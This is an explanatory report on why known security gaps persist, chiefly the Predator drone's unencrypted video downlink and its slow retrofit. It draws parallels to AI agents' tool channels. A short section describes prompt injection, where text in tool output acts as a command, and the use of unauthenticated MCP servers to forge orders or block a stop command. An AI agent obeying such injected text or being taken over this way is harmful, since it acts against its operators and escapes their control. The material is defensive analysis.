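# Why Known Security Gaps Persist in Fielded Autonomous Systems, and What That Implies for AI Agents

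## What are command and control channels, and what protects them?

A command and control channel is the link that carries orders to a remote system and status reports back from it. Drones, satellites and much industrial machinery depend on such channels, as do AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Two techniques provide most of a channel's protection. Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read it, and authentication checks that a message comes from its claimed source or that a user is who they claim to be. Both are decades old, yet armed forces and software developers have put systems into service without one or both, in some cases knowingly. In the best documented example, insurgents in Iraq were able to watch unencrypted video from US Predator drones.

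### What travels between a drone and the ground

The control link carries commands to the drone and its equipment. Status reports travel back to the pilot with the aircraft's position and condition. A working paper on the site of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, treats these two flows as a single logical connection, whatever radios or satellites carry it. The video downlink is a separate flow that carries the camera picture from the drone to people on the ground. The textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* groups camera data and flight data into one downlink, which is reasonable for radio engineering. The difference matters for security, though, because flight data goes to the pilot, while the picture may go to many people who don't control the drone.

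The physical path between a drone and its pilot can be long. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), which concerns links for lower-risk drone flights, describes a typical chain: a radio hop to a mobile mast or satellite, a core network, and then one or more internet providers between that network and the pilot. The drone's operator may own none of this equipment, in which case they cannot secure the path by guarding it and have to protect the messages instead.

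An outsider who reads the control link can learn where the aircraft is going and what interests its crew, but the crew still flies it. Forged commands are far worse because they can give someone else control of the aircraft. If the link is blocked, the aircraft has no pilot and must do whatever its makers programmed for that event. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that interference or an attack over the internet can stop a link from working, and that false signals can compromise it.

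An outsider can use an aircraft's status reports to cause harm indirectly. Reading them reveals the aircraft's position. False reports mislead the pilot into sending genuine commands that are wrong for the actual situation, and missing reports leave the pilot unsure whether earlier commands took effect.

The obvious worry with video is interception, because people under surveillance may discover that a drone is watching them. Forged video could lead troops to act on false information, and a blocked feed takes away a view they may need at that moment. None of these attacks gives an outsider control of the aircraft. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this distinction in *Intercepting Predator Video* in December 2009, explaining that the insurgents could watch but not steer because the control link was encrypted and the video downlink was not.

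### Five kinds of protection

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes three of the standard terms for these harms from US law. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it. Availability means that people can get and use it reliably and in time.

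A system may need one kind of protection much more than another. NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a large military installation. The plant's managers find no potential harm if outsiders read its sensor data, but a high potential impact if someone alters the data or cuts it off. A drone's control link is similar, although few commanders would say its secrecy has no value. An official who asks only whether a link is secret can miss the larger danger that someone will alter or block its signals.

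Aviation regulators also use the word "integrity" in a narrower sense, for the chance that a message arrives with an undetected error. The Civil Aviation Authority proposes to accept the ordinary error checks of internet traffic as adequate integrity for lower-risk flights. Those checks catch errors caused by noise, but Barker and Barker (2025) point out in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft, that non-cryptographic checks cannot reliably detect deliberate changes. The aviation regulator treats deliberate changes separately and mentions that a risk assessment may call for authenticating the endpoints. Still, a link could meet an integrity requirement without any protection against forgery.

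Authentication closes that gap. Barker and Barker divide it into identity authentication, which checks who is trying to use a system; source authentication, which checks who created or sent a message; and integrity authentication, which checks whether the message has changed. A remote system that takes orders must verify both the source and the integrity of each one. A definition from military communications security, which NIST reproduces in its glossary, describes the purpose as protecting a system "against acceptance of fraudulent transmission".

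Authorization is the decision about what a user or program may do, and it normally comes after authentication. A guard authenticates a visitor by checking their papers, then authorizes them by handing over the key to one particular room.

Encrypting a message does not authenticate it, though people often assume it does. NIST's *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes* gives the example of someone who generates a random key, encrypts it and sends it over a public network. If the message is changed on the way, by accident or on purpose, the recipient decrypts it to a different string of random-looking digits and cannot necessarily tell that it was changed. Similarly, an autopilot that decrypts an altered order may still get a compass heading between 0 and 359, and nothing in the encryption shows that the pilot never sent it. NIST therefore recommends methods that encrypt and authenticate together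 as the default wherever feasible. It would leave authentication out only where an application cannot tolerate the extra data that authentication adds to each message.

Authentication without encryption is possible too. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, exchanges messages with the ground through the MAVLink protocol. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the software can attach a 13-byte signature to every message it sends and check incoming messages using a secret key that both ends share, but the content stays readable. So calling a link "secure", or even "encrypted", does not make clear which of these protections it has.

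### Why keys are harder than scrambling

Encryption and cryptographic authentication both depend on keys. A key is a value that lets its holder perform, reverse or verify a cryptographic operation that nobody else can. Barker and Barker compare it to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe is useless against a thief who knows the combination. Key management means generating, storing, distributing, using and destroying keys, and a key can be lost at any of these steps.

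Schneier wrote that encrypting the data is the easiest part, "just a software routine and you're done". Managing keys gets harder as the number and variety of people who need them grow. In his account, the Predator's control link was manageable because its pilots sat at bases in the United States. The video went to people of different nationalities and security clearances, on different terminals, in places that kept changing. Steven Bellovin's *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) adds that a video downlink is a broadcast, so two parties cannot simply agree on a key between themselves. The simple schemes for giving every receiver a key fail if an enemy captures a single ground station, and the better schemes are complicated to run, perhaps too complicated for soldiers with little training in them.

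Shared keys weaken authentication as well. If ten people hold the same key, a valid signature proves only that one of them sent the message. Bad key management can also hurt availability, because a soldier whose terminal lacks the current key loses the picture just as if an enemy had jammed it. Protecting one property can weaken another, so the decision to encrypt is less automatic than it looks to outsiders.

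Barker and Barker allow a device or running program to own and use a key, but they require a human sponsor to stay responsible for managing the key. That rule predates the spread of AI agents and applies to them directly.

### The channel of an AI agent

While a drone sits at the end of its command channel, an AI agent sits in the middle, taking orders from its operator and issuing its own to software tools. WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*, a vendor's guide, describes the sequence. The user makes a request. The model selects a tool and fills in the details of the call, and the software around the model routes the call to a server. The server acts on a system such as a database or a messaging service and returns the result, which the model uses in its response.

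The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a host application runs one or more clients, which send requests to MCP servers, the programs that offer tools or data to agents. Each request is self-contained, so a server that checks the caller's identity needs proof of it with every request.

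The harms are similar to those for a drone. An attacker who reads the operator's instructions learns the operator's business, and one who forges them can use the agent with the operator's permissions. An attacker who blocks them can keep the agent from receiving an order to stop. The agent's calls to its tools are also orders, and the tools can be powerful. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, mentions tools that access files, query databases and run commands. An attacker can use these tools directly if the server accepts calls from anyone.

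MCP has an optional mechanism against this. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a separate authorization server issues the client an access token, which the client attaches to each request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for that server. It returns one error code if a request has no valid token and another if the token is valid but does not cover the requested action. The first is roughly a failure of authentication and the second a failure of authorization, though the specification uses "authorization" for both.

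| Drone | AI agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Operator's instructions; the agent's calls to tools | A forged order |
| Status reports | Tools' reports that an action succeeded or failed | A false report that prompts a wrong next step |
| Video downlink | Documents, messages and records that tools return | Disclosure; for agents, also text that changes what the agent does |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Drone video goes to people, who can doubt a picture that looks strange. An AI agent's tool output goes back into the same model that chooses the next action, so text the agent was only meant to read can act as a command. This problem is known as prompt injection. Authentication only partly helps, because it can establish that an email came from the company's mail server, but that server delivers email from strangers as well as from the operator.

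### When a gap counts as known

A known gap is a missing protection that responsible officials or developers knew about while the system was in use. The term excludes programming errors that nobody had found and protections that were present but failed, such as an encrypted link whose key an enemy had captured. Better testing may catch undiscovered errors and better upkeep may prevent failures, but neither does much to close a known gap.

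Official labels do not always show which of these applies. In March 2026 the US vulnerability database published an entry on PX4, NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), under the heading "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the weakness critical and attributes it to MAVLink not requiring cryptographic authentication by default. Although a database entry suggests a discovery, PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* describes this default as intentional for development and testing, and instructs anyone who puts a drone into real use to secure the link.

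That guide is good evidence that PX4's developers know of the gap. It is weaker evidence of when they learned of it, because it is undated and they may have written it in response to the finding. The optional signing feature is stronger evidence, because its designers must have known of the gap before they built something to fill it. Neither shows what the operator of a particular drone knew.

A gap therefore counts as known only if a record describes the missing protection, reached someone responsible for the system, and dates from before or during the system's service. For US government systems, the natural place to look for such a record is the file supporting the official approval to operate. According to Howard's *Glossary*, this file includes the security plan, the results of the security assessment, and a plan of action with milestones. An assessment that lists a missing protection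 shows that the gap was known. If the system is already in use, a plan to add the protection in a later year shows that officials meant to operate without it until then. Audit reports and budget requests can serve the same purpose. Press reports are weaker evidence. Bellovin cites CBS News for the claim that the Pentagon had known about the open video for at least ten years, but that claim doesn't identify anyone who could have ordered a fix.

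For software, the specification itself may record that a gap was known. An earlier edition of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and that developers should add consent and access controls, so its designers clearly knew its limits. But optional protection does not leave a gap in every deployment. A server that runs on the same computer as the agent can take its credentials from that computer, and the specification tells developers to do this. The gap opens when someone makes an unprotected server accessible to strangers, and whether the gap was known then depends on what that person knew.

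A known gap is not necessarily a mistake. US federal guidance, as reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, defines adequate security as security "commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of harm", which leaves room for a deliberate decision to do without a protection. Showing that officials made such a decision requires evidence that they chose to leave the gap, as well as that they knew about it: a signed risk acceptance (a formal decision to operate a system despite a known weakness), a waiver, or a proposed fix that someone with the authority to fund it turned down. If the file contains a warning but no response, the gap was still known, but it is much harder to say that anyone weighed it.

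## What happened to the Predator's video feed, and who knew it was open?

The Predator was an urgent purchase. In early 1993 President Bill Clinton complained that neither the armed forces nor the intelligence agencies could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo. John Deutch, an under secretary of defense, responded that July with a program for a long-endurance drone. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents that the journalist Richard Whittle obtained, summarizes Deutch's requirements. The aircraft had to fly 500 miles from its launch point, stay over a target for at least 24 hours, carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors and send back pictures while its crew flew it by satellite. The summary lists no requirement to protect the pictures.

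The Defense Department bought the Predator in 1994. The Army began flying it over Bosnia by remote control from Taszár, Hungary, in March 1996, and the Air Force took over that September. *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), the Wall Street Journal story that made the case famous, cites current and former officials who said the government had known since the Bosnia campaign that the video downlink was open, but the Pentagon had assumed local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. The officials spoke anonymously and more than a decade after the events, so any written record from the 1990s carries more weight than their recollections.

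### The record from the 1990s

One such document is weak evidence. On 2 February 1996 Paul Kaminski, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and technology, announced an $88 million system for getting more information to troops in Bosnia. Officials planned to send Predator video to the United States by undersea cable and broadcast it across the region from a commercial satellite. The initial order covered 45 sets of receiving equipment. CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*, a 2009 review of missed warnings, quoted Kaminski as saying that this gave "a broader distribution path to anybody who's in that downward receiving beam". CBS suggested that the remark might explain how Iraq later obtained drone video.

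The full transcript, the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1996), does not support this. When a reporter asked about security, an official replied that encryption devices from the National Security Agency (NSA) protected the individual links and that the system was "fully encrypted, end to end". According to another answer, a viewer in the beam would need decryption equipment as well as a dish. The briefing shows that in 1996 the Pentagon could encrypt drone video and planned to equip dozens of sites to decrypt it.

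But the assurance may not have covered the video's whole route. FlightGlobal described the broadcast as starting at the Predator's ground station, and the officials at the briefing described the real-time links from the aircraft to the broadcast site as unfinished work. The video could have left the aircraft unencrypted and been encrypted only on the ground. That would reconcile the briefing with what the Journal's officials remembered, but nobody at the briefing said this was the case.

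According to CBS, Major Jeffrey Stephenson noted in a presentation at the Air Force's School of Advanced Airpower Studies in Alabama that "the Predator UAV is designed to operate with unencrypted data links". CBS dates the presentation to October 1999, while Wired magazine has dated the same sentence to 1996. The CBS date is better supported because it comes with a month, a place and an author, although Stephenson could have been repeating an older document. Either way, the Air Force had a written record of the gap years before the invasion of Iraq.

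Stephenson described the drone as "designed to operate" without encryption, so the gap was not a production-line oversight. His presentation at a staff school shows that the fact circulated among officers, but not that anyone with the power to order a fix received it as a warning. Stephenson also expected the next generation of high-altitude drones to be capable of encryption. The Air Force had hoped to replace the Predator with one of them, the stealthy DarkStar, but the Defense Department told its manufacturer in 1999 that the program would end. The Predator stayed in service with its video still unencrypted.

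### A hobbyist's discovery and a new audience

In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby came across NATO surveillance video from the Balkans. CBS reported the find that year, making the weakness public, and in 2009 said the US military had decided "to essentially let it slide". CBS connected the video with the Kosovo war, whereas InformationWeek's *Pig Latin, Anyone?* places it in Macedonia. The Kosovo war ended in 1999, so if the engineer was watching live in 2002, he was probably seeing one of the peacekeeping missions that followed. *UAV video remains free to download*, an article on Military.com, adds that people in Bosnia found it harder to watch the Disney Channel than live US military video. That story sounds like a joke exaggerated in retelling, and the CBS report is stronger evidence.

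In the same year the US military began to share drone video much more widely by developing the Remotely Operated Video Enhanced Receiver (ROVER), a ground terminal on which troops could watch what an aircraft overhead was filming. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2010) traces the idea to a Special Forces soldier and says the terminal was improvised to meet a life-or-death need. Existing military radios could not handle encrypted drone video, so the Air Force developers used the unencrypted signal. An Air Force officer who knew the program gave Wired a similar account, which Gizmodo's *Insurgents’ $26 Drone Video Hack Works On Almost Every Military Plane* reprints. The officer wrote that the first terminals were "fielded so fast that it was done with an unencrypted signal" and that an enemy could jam that signal as well as intercept it.

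ROVER was first used with Predators and crewed AC-130 gunships. Its success led the military to fit more aircraft to transmit to ROVER terminals, which spread the gap. By the end of 2009, according to Wired, these included nearly every type of combat airplane the military flew, among them F-16 and F/A-18 fighters, A-10 attack planes, Harriers and B-1B bombers. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had thousands of the terminals. *Militants Can Snoop On Most U.S. Warplanes* (Shachtman, 2009) reported, citing multiple military sources, that the weakness extended to all kinds of combat aircraft, crewed and uncrewed. It also reported that the military was working on a fix.

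When only one drone sent unencrypted video, the Air Force could in principle have solved the problem by retrofitting that drone and its ground stations. Once thousands of soldiers relied on a common terminal, an aircraft that switched to encryption before the terminals could receive it would have cut off video to the troops below. A military official told an Army aviation conference in November 2009 that the current terminal received only unencrypted signals.

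The terminals were also starting to combine video with limited control. The fifth generation, a handheld device that the Air Force introduced around 2009, cost about $35,000, and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009) reports that its user could direct the drone's camera. Nothing in that account suggests that camera commands were sent unprotected.

### The Joint Staff hears the problem and sets it aside

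Members of the Joint Staff, who work for the military's top officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the gap in 2004 and again in 2005, according to two officers with direct knowledge of the talks. The Journal published their account in a second story, and Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004* carried part of it.

The officers feared that Russia or China would intercept the video, alter it and feed it to American commanders. One officer imagined a commander seeing an empty landscape "and then having an enemy tank brigade come roaring into your command post". Encryption alone might not have protected the video's integrity. The officers hardly discussed interception by insurgents, the threat that later made headlines, because drones were not yet common in Iraq and Afghanistan and they did not think the militants there were technically capable.

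More senior members of the Joint Staff largely dismissed the concern. They gave priority to immediate dangers, such as the roadside bombs that were killing troops at the time.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a decision about the open video before 2009. Officers identified the missing protection and raised it with their superiors, who rejected their argument about Russia and China. The weakness remained under those superiors' successors and mattered in Iraq. But the account comes from two unnamed participants on the losing side, speaking five years later, when events had made them look prescient. It also does not establish that the senior officers formally accepted the risk, or that anyone had presented them with a costed fix.

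Evidence against the assumption about local adversaries appeared during these talks. In 2005 Charles Duelfer, a special advisor to the director of the CIA, completed a report on Iraq under Saddam Hussein. As CBS summarizes it, Saddam had assigned a young relative with a master's degree in computer science to intercept American satellite transmissions, and had secretly given him an office in a Baghdad aerospace research center. The report names him only as "Usama". Saddam's minister of industry said that before the invasion he was shown live overhead video, supposedly of US bases in Turkey, Kuwait and Qatar. Duelfer's team thought Usama had probably found an unencrypted satellite feed from US drones.

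The finding rests on a former minister's memory and an inference about what he saw. It also concerns a government with a research center, which officials could reasonably have considered more capable than a militia. Even so, the CIA had now published a probable case of interception in Iraq, where US forces were fighting, and anyone who still assumed that nobody there could do it was disregarding that report.

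### The laptops

In December 2008, US troops in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained recordings of Predator video. A person familiar with reports on the matter told Gorman and colleagues there was evidence that "this was not a one-time deal". In July 2009, troops found more recordings on other militants' laptops and signs that several extremist groups were sharing them. The same story describes these recordings as "days and days and hours and hours of proof". Some officials concluded that groups trained and funded by Iran were regularly intercepting the video. The interception software was an ordinary commercial product that sold for about $26, and one of its developers said he had no idea anyone could use it this way.

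The Journal clearly states that one laptop was captured in December 2008 and several more in July 2009, and IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* gives the same dates. Two other news reports that draw on the Journal for the captures conflict with this timeline. De Luce's (2009) AFP article, *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, puts the first evidence in July 2009 and seems to have merged the two discoveries. HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* dates the first laptop to December 2008 in one paragraph and July 2008 in another, and the second date is most likely a slip for July 2009.

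The Pentagon's first memorandum on encrypting this kind of video is from April 2009, four months after the first laptop was captured, three months before the others and eight months before the press found out. Officials had therefore begun to reconsider encryption before the front-page story appeared, although CBS wondered whether it took that story to make them do so. The memorandum's timing fits better with a response to the first captured laptop, but cannot alone prove that the laptop prompted it.

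It is less clear which transmissions the militants received. CBS assumed that they had picked up video relayed by satellite, which a Predator uses when terrain or distance blocks its direct link. StrategyPage maintained in 2009 that the direct broadcast to ground terminals was the open one and that nobody on the ground could intercept the satellite signal. The claim about the satellite signal is too sweeping, given the British engineer's find in 2002 and Duelfer's conclusion about the Baghdad research center. But those two cases do not show what happened in Iraq in 2008, and Gorman and colleagues write only of an unencrypted downlink between the aircraft and ground control. The militants could have received either kind of transmission, or both. The distinction mattered to the Air Force because encrypting one path would not protect the other.

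### What officials admitted in December 2009

On 16 December 2009, Lieutenant General David Deptula, who oversaw the Air Force's drone program, told reporters that signals sent over great distances "are subject to listening and exploitation" and that the military was working on better encryption. News of the interceptions broke the next day. Gorman and colleagues reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had directed James Clapper, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, to assess them, and that Clapper had found a shortcoming in the security of the drone network. By then, the department's leadership certainly knew about the problem.

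An anonymous defense official told AFP that the Journal's report was accurate (*US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, 2009), and HeraldNet quoted a second anonymous official who knew of at least one interception in Afghanistan. Dale Meyerrose spoke on the record. He had worked to field the drones as a senior Air Force officer in the 1990s and later became chief information officer of the US intelligence community. He compared the militants to criminals listening to police scanners and said the early drones used commercial equipment that could become vulnerable to interception over time.

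Meyerrose described a weakness that developed with age, while Stephenson's presentation described one that was there by design. Both may be right. The signal was open from the beginning, but few people in the 1990s had the means to watch it. By 2008, the necessary software cost less than a tank of gas. A judgment about adversaries that was defensible during the Bosnia operations no longer held, and nobody appears to have revisited it until troops found the recordings.

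An official told the Journal that the interceptions had harmed no troops and compromised no missions. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also said publicly that there were no reports of operational damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But an anonymous Air Force officer told Air Force Times that when US forces went after one militia, Kata'ib Hezbollah, its members "sometimes seemed to have better early warning", in remarks Big Think quotes by way of Wired. Troops eventually raided one of the militia's safe houses in Baghdad. The pattern the officer described could have had other causes, such as informants. Still, if a militia used the video to evade raids, an official counting harmed troops and compromised missions could easily miss it.

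No source reports that anyone took control of an aircraft, and officials cited by the Journal, AFP and HeraldNet had no evidence of it. HeraldNet's official had no evidence of jamming either. This is consistent with Schneier's claim that the control link "always has been" encrypted, but it doesn't confirm it, because militants might have failed to seize a drone for other reasons, such as a lack of skill or equipment. Schneier cites no source for the claim, and in a comment under his essay he wrote that he lacked the information for a complete threat analysis. StrategyPage agrees that the openly broadcast signals did not include those controlling the aircraft, but it is also a secondary source. Some official wording is less specific. Stephenson wrote of unencrypted "data links," and in a later budget document the U.S. Air Force promised to "develop and incorporate encryption" for the Predator's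 data links without specifying which ones. The phrase could refer to several video links. Schneier is probably right about the aircraft's routine operation, but he is the only source for the word "always."

### "Taken care of"

On the day of the Journal's story, the official who spoke to AFP called the interceptions "an old issue that's been addressed" and said the problem had been "taken care of", but would not discuss the details. Other officials gave different accounts that week. Some told the Journal that the military was still working to encrypt video from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that it was unclear whether the problem had been completely resolved. HeraldNet's sources described a lengthy upgrade covering at least 600 unmanned aircraft and thousands of ground stations. Air Force officials told the Washington Post that encrypting video from the Predator and its larger successor,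 the Reaper, would take until at least 2014.

The official who said the problem had been "taken care of" may have meant only the places where interception had occurred, which would make the contradiction smaller than it looks. HeraldNet reports that systems in key threat areas came first and that officials quickly began some technical adjustments after the laptops turned up. Another official told De Luce that the military routinely encrypted some sensitive video. But the problem had not been fixed across the whole fleet. In its fiscal 2011 Predator budget, the U.S. Air Force was still planning to develop encryption for the data links.

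On 29 October 2012 Wired reported that the military had still not secured the transmissions of more than half its Predators and Reapers. The New American's *28 device makes drone video feed available to anyone* reproduces that passage. Wired also gave a more precise figure of 30 to 50 percent, probably meaning the share of aircraft with full encryption, given its sentence about the fleet. Military.com misread the figure as the share of the job completed, and Jonjic-Beitter, writing for the German site netzpolitik.org, misread it as the share of transmitted data that was fully encrypted. Such a wide range suggests an estimate by someone close to the program rather than an official count. The articles that repeated the figure don't corroborate it, since they all go back to Wired.

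*Majority of US drones still openly broadcasting secret video*, another summary of the Wired report, gives 2014 as the deadline for retrofitting the whole fleet, which was then two years away. At least half of these aircraft still lacked full encryption nearly four years after the first laptop was found, even though the defense secretary had been told and the press was covering the problem.

### Did the military finish by 2014?

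The Air Force finished developing the equipment needed to secure the Predator's video feed but may not have finished installing it. The equipment was a new transceiver called VORTEX, which could send encrypted video directly from the aircraft to troops below. The U.S. Air Force's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (April 2013) showed the transceiver still in development, on a schedule that ran to the second quarter of 2014. In the next year's budget, the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1 Predator A UAV* listed VORTEX among the accomplishments of fiscal 2013, ahead of schedule. However, these research and development budgets record when engineers completed the design and integrated it with the aircraft, not how many Predators in service carried it.

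The Reaper's record is less favorable. It comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reviews major weapons every year independently of the services that buy them. In fiscal 2013, the Air Force was building an older version of the Reaper, Block 1, and preparing a newer one, Block 5, whose design included encrypted data links. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* for that year reported that special operations forces had sent encrypted high-definition video from a Reaper to troops with VORTEX terminals, but called this a limited capability meant for an urgent need. The software was so late that the Air Force canceled plans to test and field it in its main Reaper fleet and deferred the improvements to a later version.

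A year later, the newer version, Block 5, was not ready either. According to DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* for fiscal 2014, the Air Force was still fielding Block 1 aircraft. Block 5 had overheated on the ground during hot-weather trials in June and July 2014, before testers could fly the planned missions, and the Air Force had not chosen a fix by the end of the fiscal year in September. Operational testing, originally due in 2013, had slipped to late fiscal 2015.

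The Air Force therefore almost certainly missed the 2014 date for the Reaper. The version it had designed with encrypted links had not begun operational testing, and the main fleet had lost its priority for the interim software. Some Block 1 Reapers may have received encryption by another route, as those flown by special operations forces did, so the shortfall could have been smaller than the test reports suggest. The Air Force's 2018 Reaper budget still listed link encryption among many upgrades, but such lists carry over from year to year and can mix finished work with new. It remains unclear whether the Air Force met the date for the Predator.

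## How did cost and schedule delay encryption?

Current and former military officials told Gorman and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal that encrypting the Predator's video "would have caused delays" and added to the aircraft's price. Some officials also had a separate concern about sharing video with troops and allies. As IEEE Spectrum noted at the time, the Journal's report did not give the size of the price increase. The officials also did not say when the decision against encryption was made. The date matters a great deal, because delay is a much better excuse if it would have kept the drone out of Bosnia in 1996 than if the decision came in 2005.

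### An experiment goes to war

The Predator began in 1994 as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a type of program in which the Defense Department builds a few prototypes from technology that already works and lets troops try them before it commits to buying more. In an ordinary program, engineers start with requirements, design to them, and test the result, so officials have several chances to ask for encryption before the aircraft enters service. The Army was flying the Predator over Bosnia two years after the demonstration began, and from then on any change to its data links meant disrupting equipment already in use.

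The congressional audit office GAO concluded in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) that demonstrations had helped the department make some well-informed decisions about which drones to buy, and that the Predator was considered technologically mature at the start. But a mature design can still lack encryption, and a program that favors existing parts tends to inherit whatever protection those parts have. A senior officer quoted in RealClearWorld's *Militants Can Snoop on Most U.S. Planes* (2009), a reprint of Shachtman's article, recalled that ROVER and the Predator were "built to be cheap" from commercial hardware and said, "We wanted to get stuff out there."

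ROVER reached troops even faster. Another officer said it was "fielded so fast" that its first units used an unencrypted signal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, ROVER never became a formal program of record, meaning an acquisition program with its own approved place in the budget. Its informal status probably helped troops get the terminals quickly, but it may also have left nobody with the responsibility or money to add encryption.

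The Air Force could change the Predator quickly when commanders wanted a new capability. In the spring of 1999, its crews could find targets but could only describe them aloud to the pilots of attack aircraft. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), on 14 April the Air Force acquisition office ordered its rapid-modification unit, Big Safari, to install a laser designator on the drone within three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because a designator changes only the aircraft, while encryption also requires a matching change in every receiver. Even so, schedule is a convincing reason for leaving encryption out of the first Predators and ROVER terminals, but a weak one for leaving it out of those the Air Force bought in later years.

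### The price of encryption in 1995

Nobody has published an estimate of how much weight and cost encryption would have added to the first Predators. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin offers an explicit conjecture that devices able to encrypt video in real time were uncommon in 1995, and that one might have made the aircraft significantly heavier and more expensive. He also doubts that the expense would have looked worthwhile when the Soviet Union was gone and the likely enemies seemed unable to intercept the video.

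The conjecture is plausible because the Predator could carry little weight, and a heavy encryptor would have left less for cameras or fuel. The Pentagon planned in 1996 to encrypt its satellite broadcast over Bosnia, so suitable equipment existed, but that equipment could sit on the ground, where weight hardly matters. It remains unknown whether anyone could then have supplied a unit light and cheap enough to fly.

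CBS News reports that General Atomics built the Predator before encryption was common, and that computer scientists at the time blamed US laws for discouraging the development and routine use of encryption. Such laws would have affected the Predator mainly because it relied on commercial equipment.

The aircraft's design made encryption even more expensive. Some of General Atomics' communications technology was proprietary, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that widely used encryption systems were not readily compatible with it. Instead of just installing a standard device, the Air Force needed someone to adapt the encryption to the link or replace the link. General Atomics was in the best position to do either because it owned the design.

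In comments to the Journal, Michael Wynne, Air Force secretary from 2005 to 2008, defended the general approach as "a balance between pragmatics and sophistication". IEEE Spectrum called this a lame excuse. Wynne's defense is more reasonable for 1995 than for his own term, when encryption was commonplace and the Predator was no longer an experiment.

CBS News also suggests bureaucratic inertia as a cause, and compares the delay to one at the Secret Service. Someone intercepted messages from President Clinton's entourage in 1997, but Secret Service agents were still sending sensitive information to unencrypted pagers on 11 September 2001. Replacing pagers is a much smaller job than refitting aircraft, which suggests that expense is not the only reason security gaps persist.

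### What had accumulated by 2009

Each aircraft and receiver that the military bought to the open standard added to the installed base, the stock of equipment that would have to be changed later. By the time the story broke, this included at least 600 unmanned aircraft and thousands of ground stations, according to a defense official who spoke to HeraldNet. Enerdyne, a company that wanted to sell upgrades for ROVER receivers, put the number of receivers at nearly 8,000. In a March 2009 announcement, carried in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Enerdyne delivers encrypted digital data link upgrade for ROVER receivers* (2009), the company valued the installed base of two ROVER models at $400 million. If the two figures cover the same terminals, that is about $50,000 each.

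It is unclear how much these counts overlap, because the official cited by HeraldNet did not say whether a ROVER terminal counted as a ground station. The counts also leave out the crewed aircraft that sent video to ROVER.

IPVM's *Hacking Military Video Surveillance Feeds* quotes US officials as saying that the network was over ten years old and that encrypting it would take more than fitting each drone with a new device. One Air Force officer told Shachtman that the military had to fix essentially everything before it could complete the change, and that most equipment would have to handle both encrypted and unencrypted video in the meantime. The military would therefore pay for two systems during the changeover, and aircraft would still have to send unencrypted video wherever troops had only old receivers.

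Officials in HeraldNet's report, however, said that the technical adjustments made after the captures in Iraq "were not difficult". They may have meant stopgaps, such as one mentioned by the senior officer in RealClearWorld's text: larger aircraft can switch off their video when no friendly troops are watching. Such measures cost little and reduce exposure, but they leave the signal unencrypted whenever someone needs it.

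Enerdyne claimed in an announcement that the military could keep its radios and antennas and add a "low-cost upgrade". It said its receiver unit would attach to a ROVER in under a minute, and that the matching unit for aircraft had been in production since June 2008. If these claims were true, the old equipment was a smaller obstacle by 2009 than officials implied. But the announcement is a sales pitch. It gives no price and does not list the Predator among the aircraft using the technology or planned to use it. Still, it shows that at least one supplier was offering to encrypt ROVER video nine months before the Journal's story.

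### When does waiting cost more?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how delay changes the price of a fix. Suppose an air force buys 40 drones and 800 receivers a year for five years, ending with 200 drones and 4,000 receivers. Encryption equipment costs $200,000 per drone and $5,000 per receiver, and design costs $5 million no matter when it is done.

If the air force waits until the end of the fifth year, it must also open up and retest finished equipment, which costs $50,000 per drone and $2,000 per receiver. Keeping old and new equipment working together during the changeover costs another $7 million.

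| Invented costs, in millions of dollars | Built in from the start | Retrofit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 5 |
| Encryption equipment | 60 | 60 |
| Opening and retesting finished units | 0 | 18 |
| Running old and new together | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 90 |

Waiting to add encryption costs an extra $25 million, and this cost grows with the size of the fleet. If the changeover cost is proportional to the number of units, a retrofit after one year costs only $5 million more than building encryption in. A short initial delay is therefore a modest expense, and an official who accepts one is not being reckless. Continuing to buy unprotected equipment after the emergency has passed is the expensive mistake.

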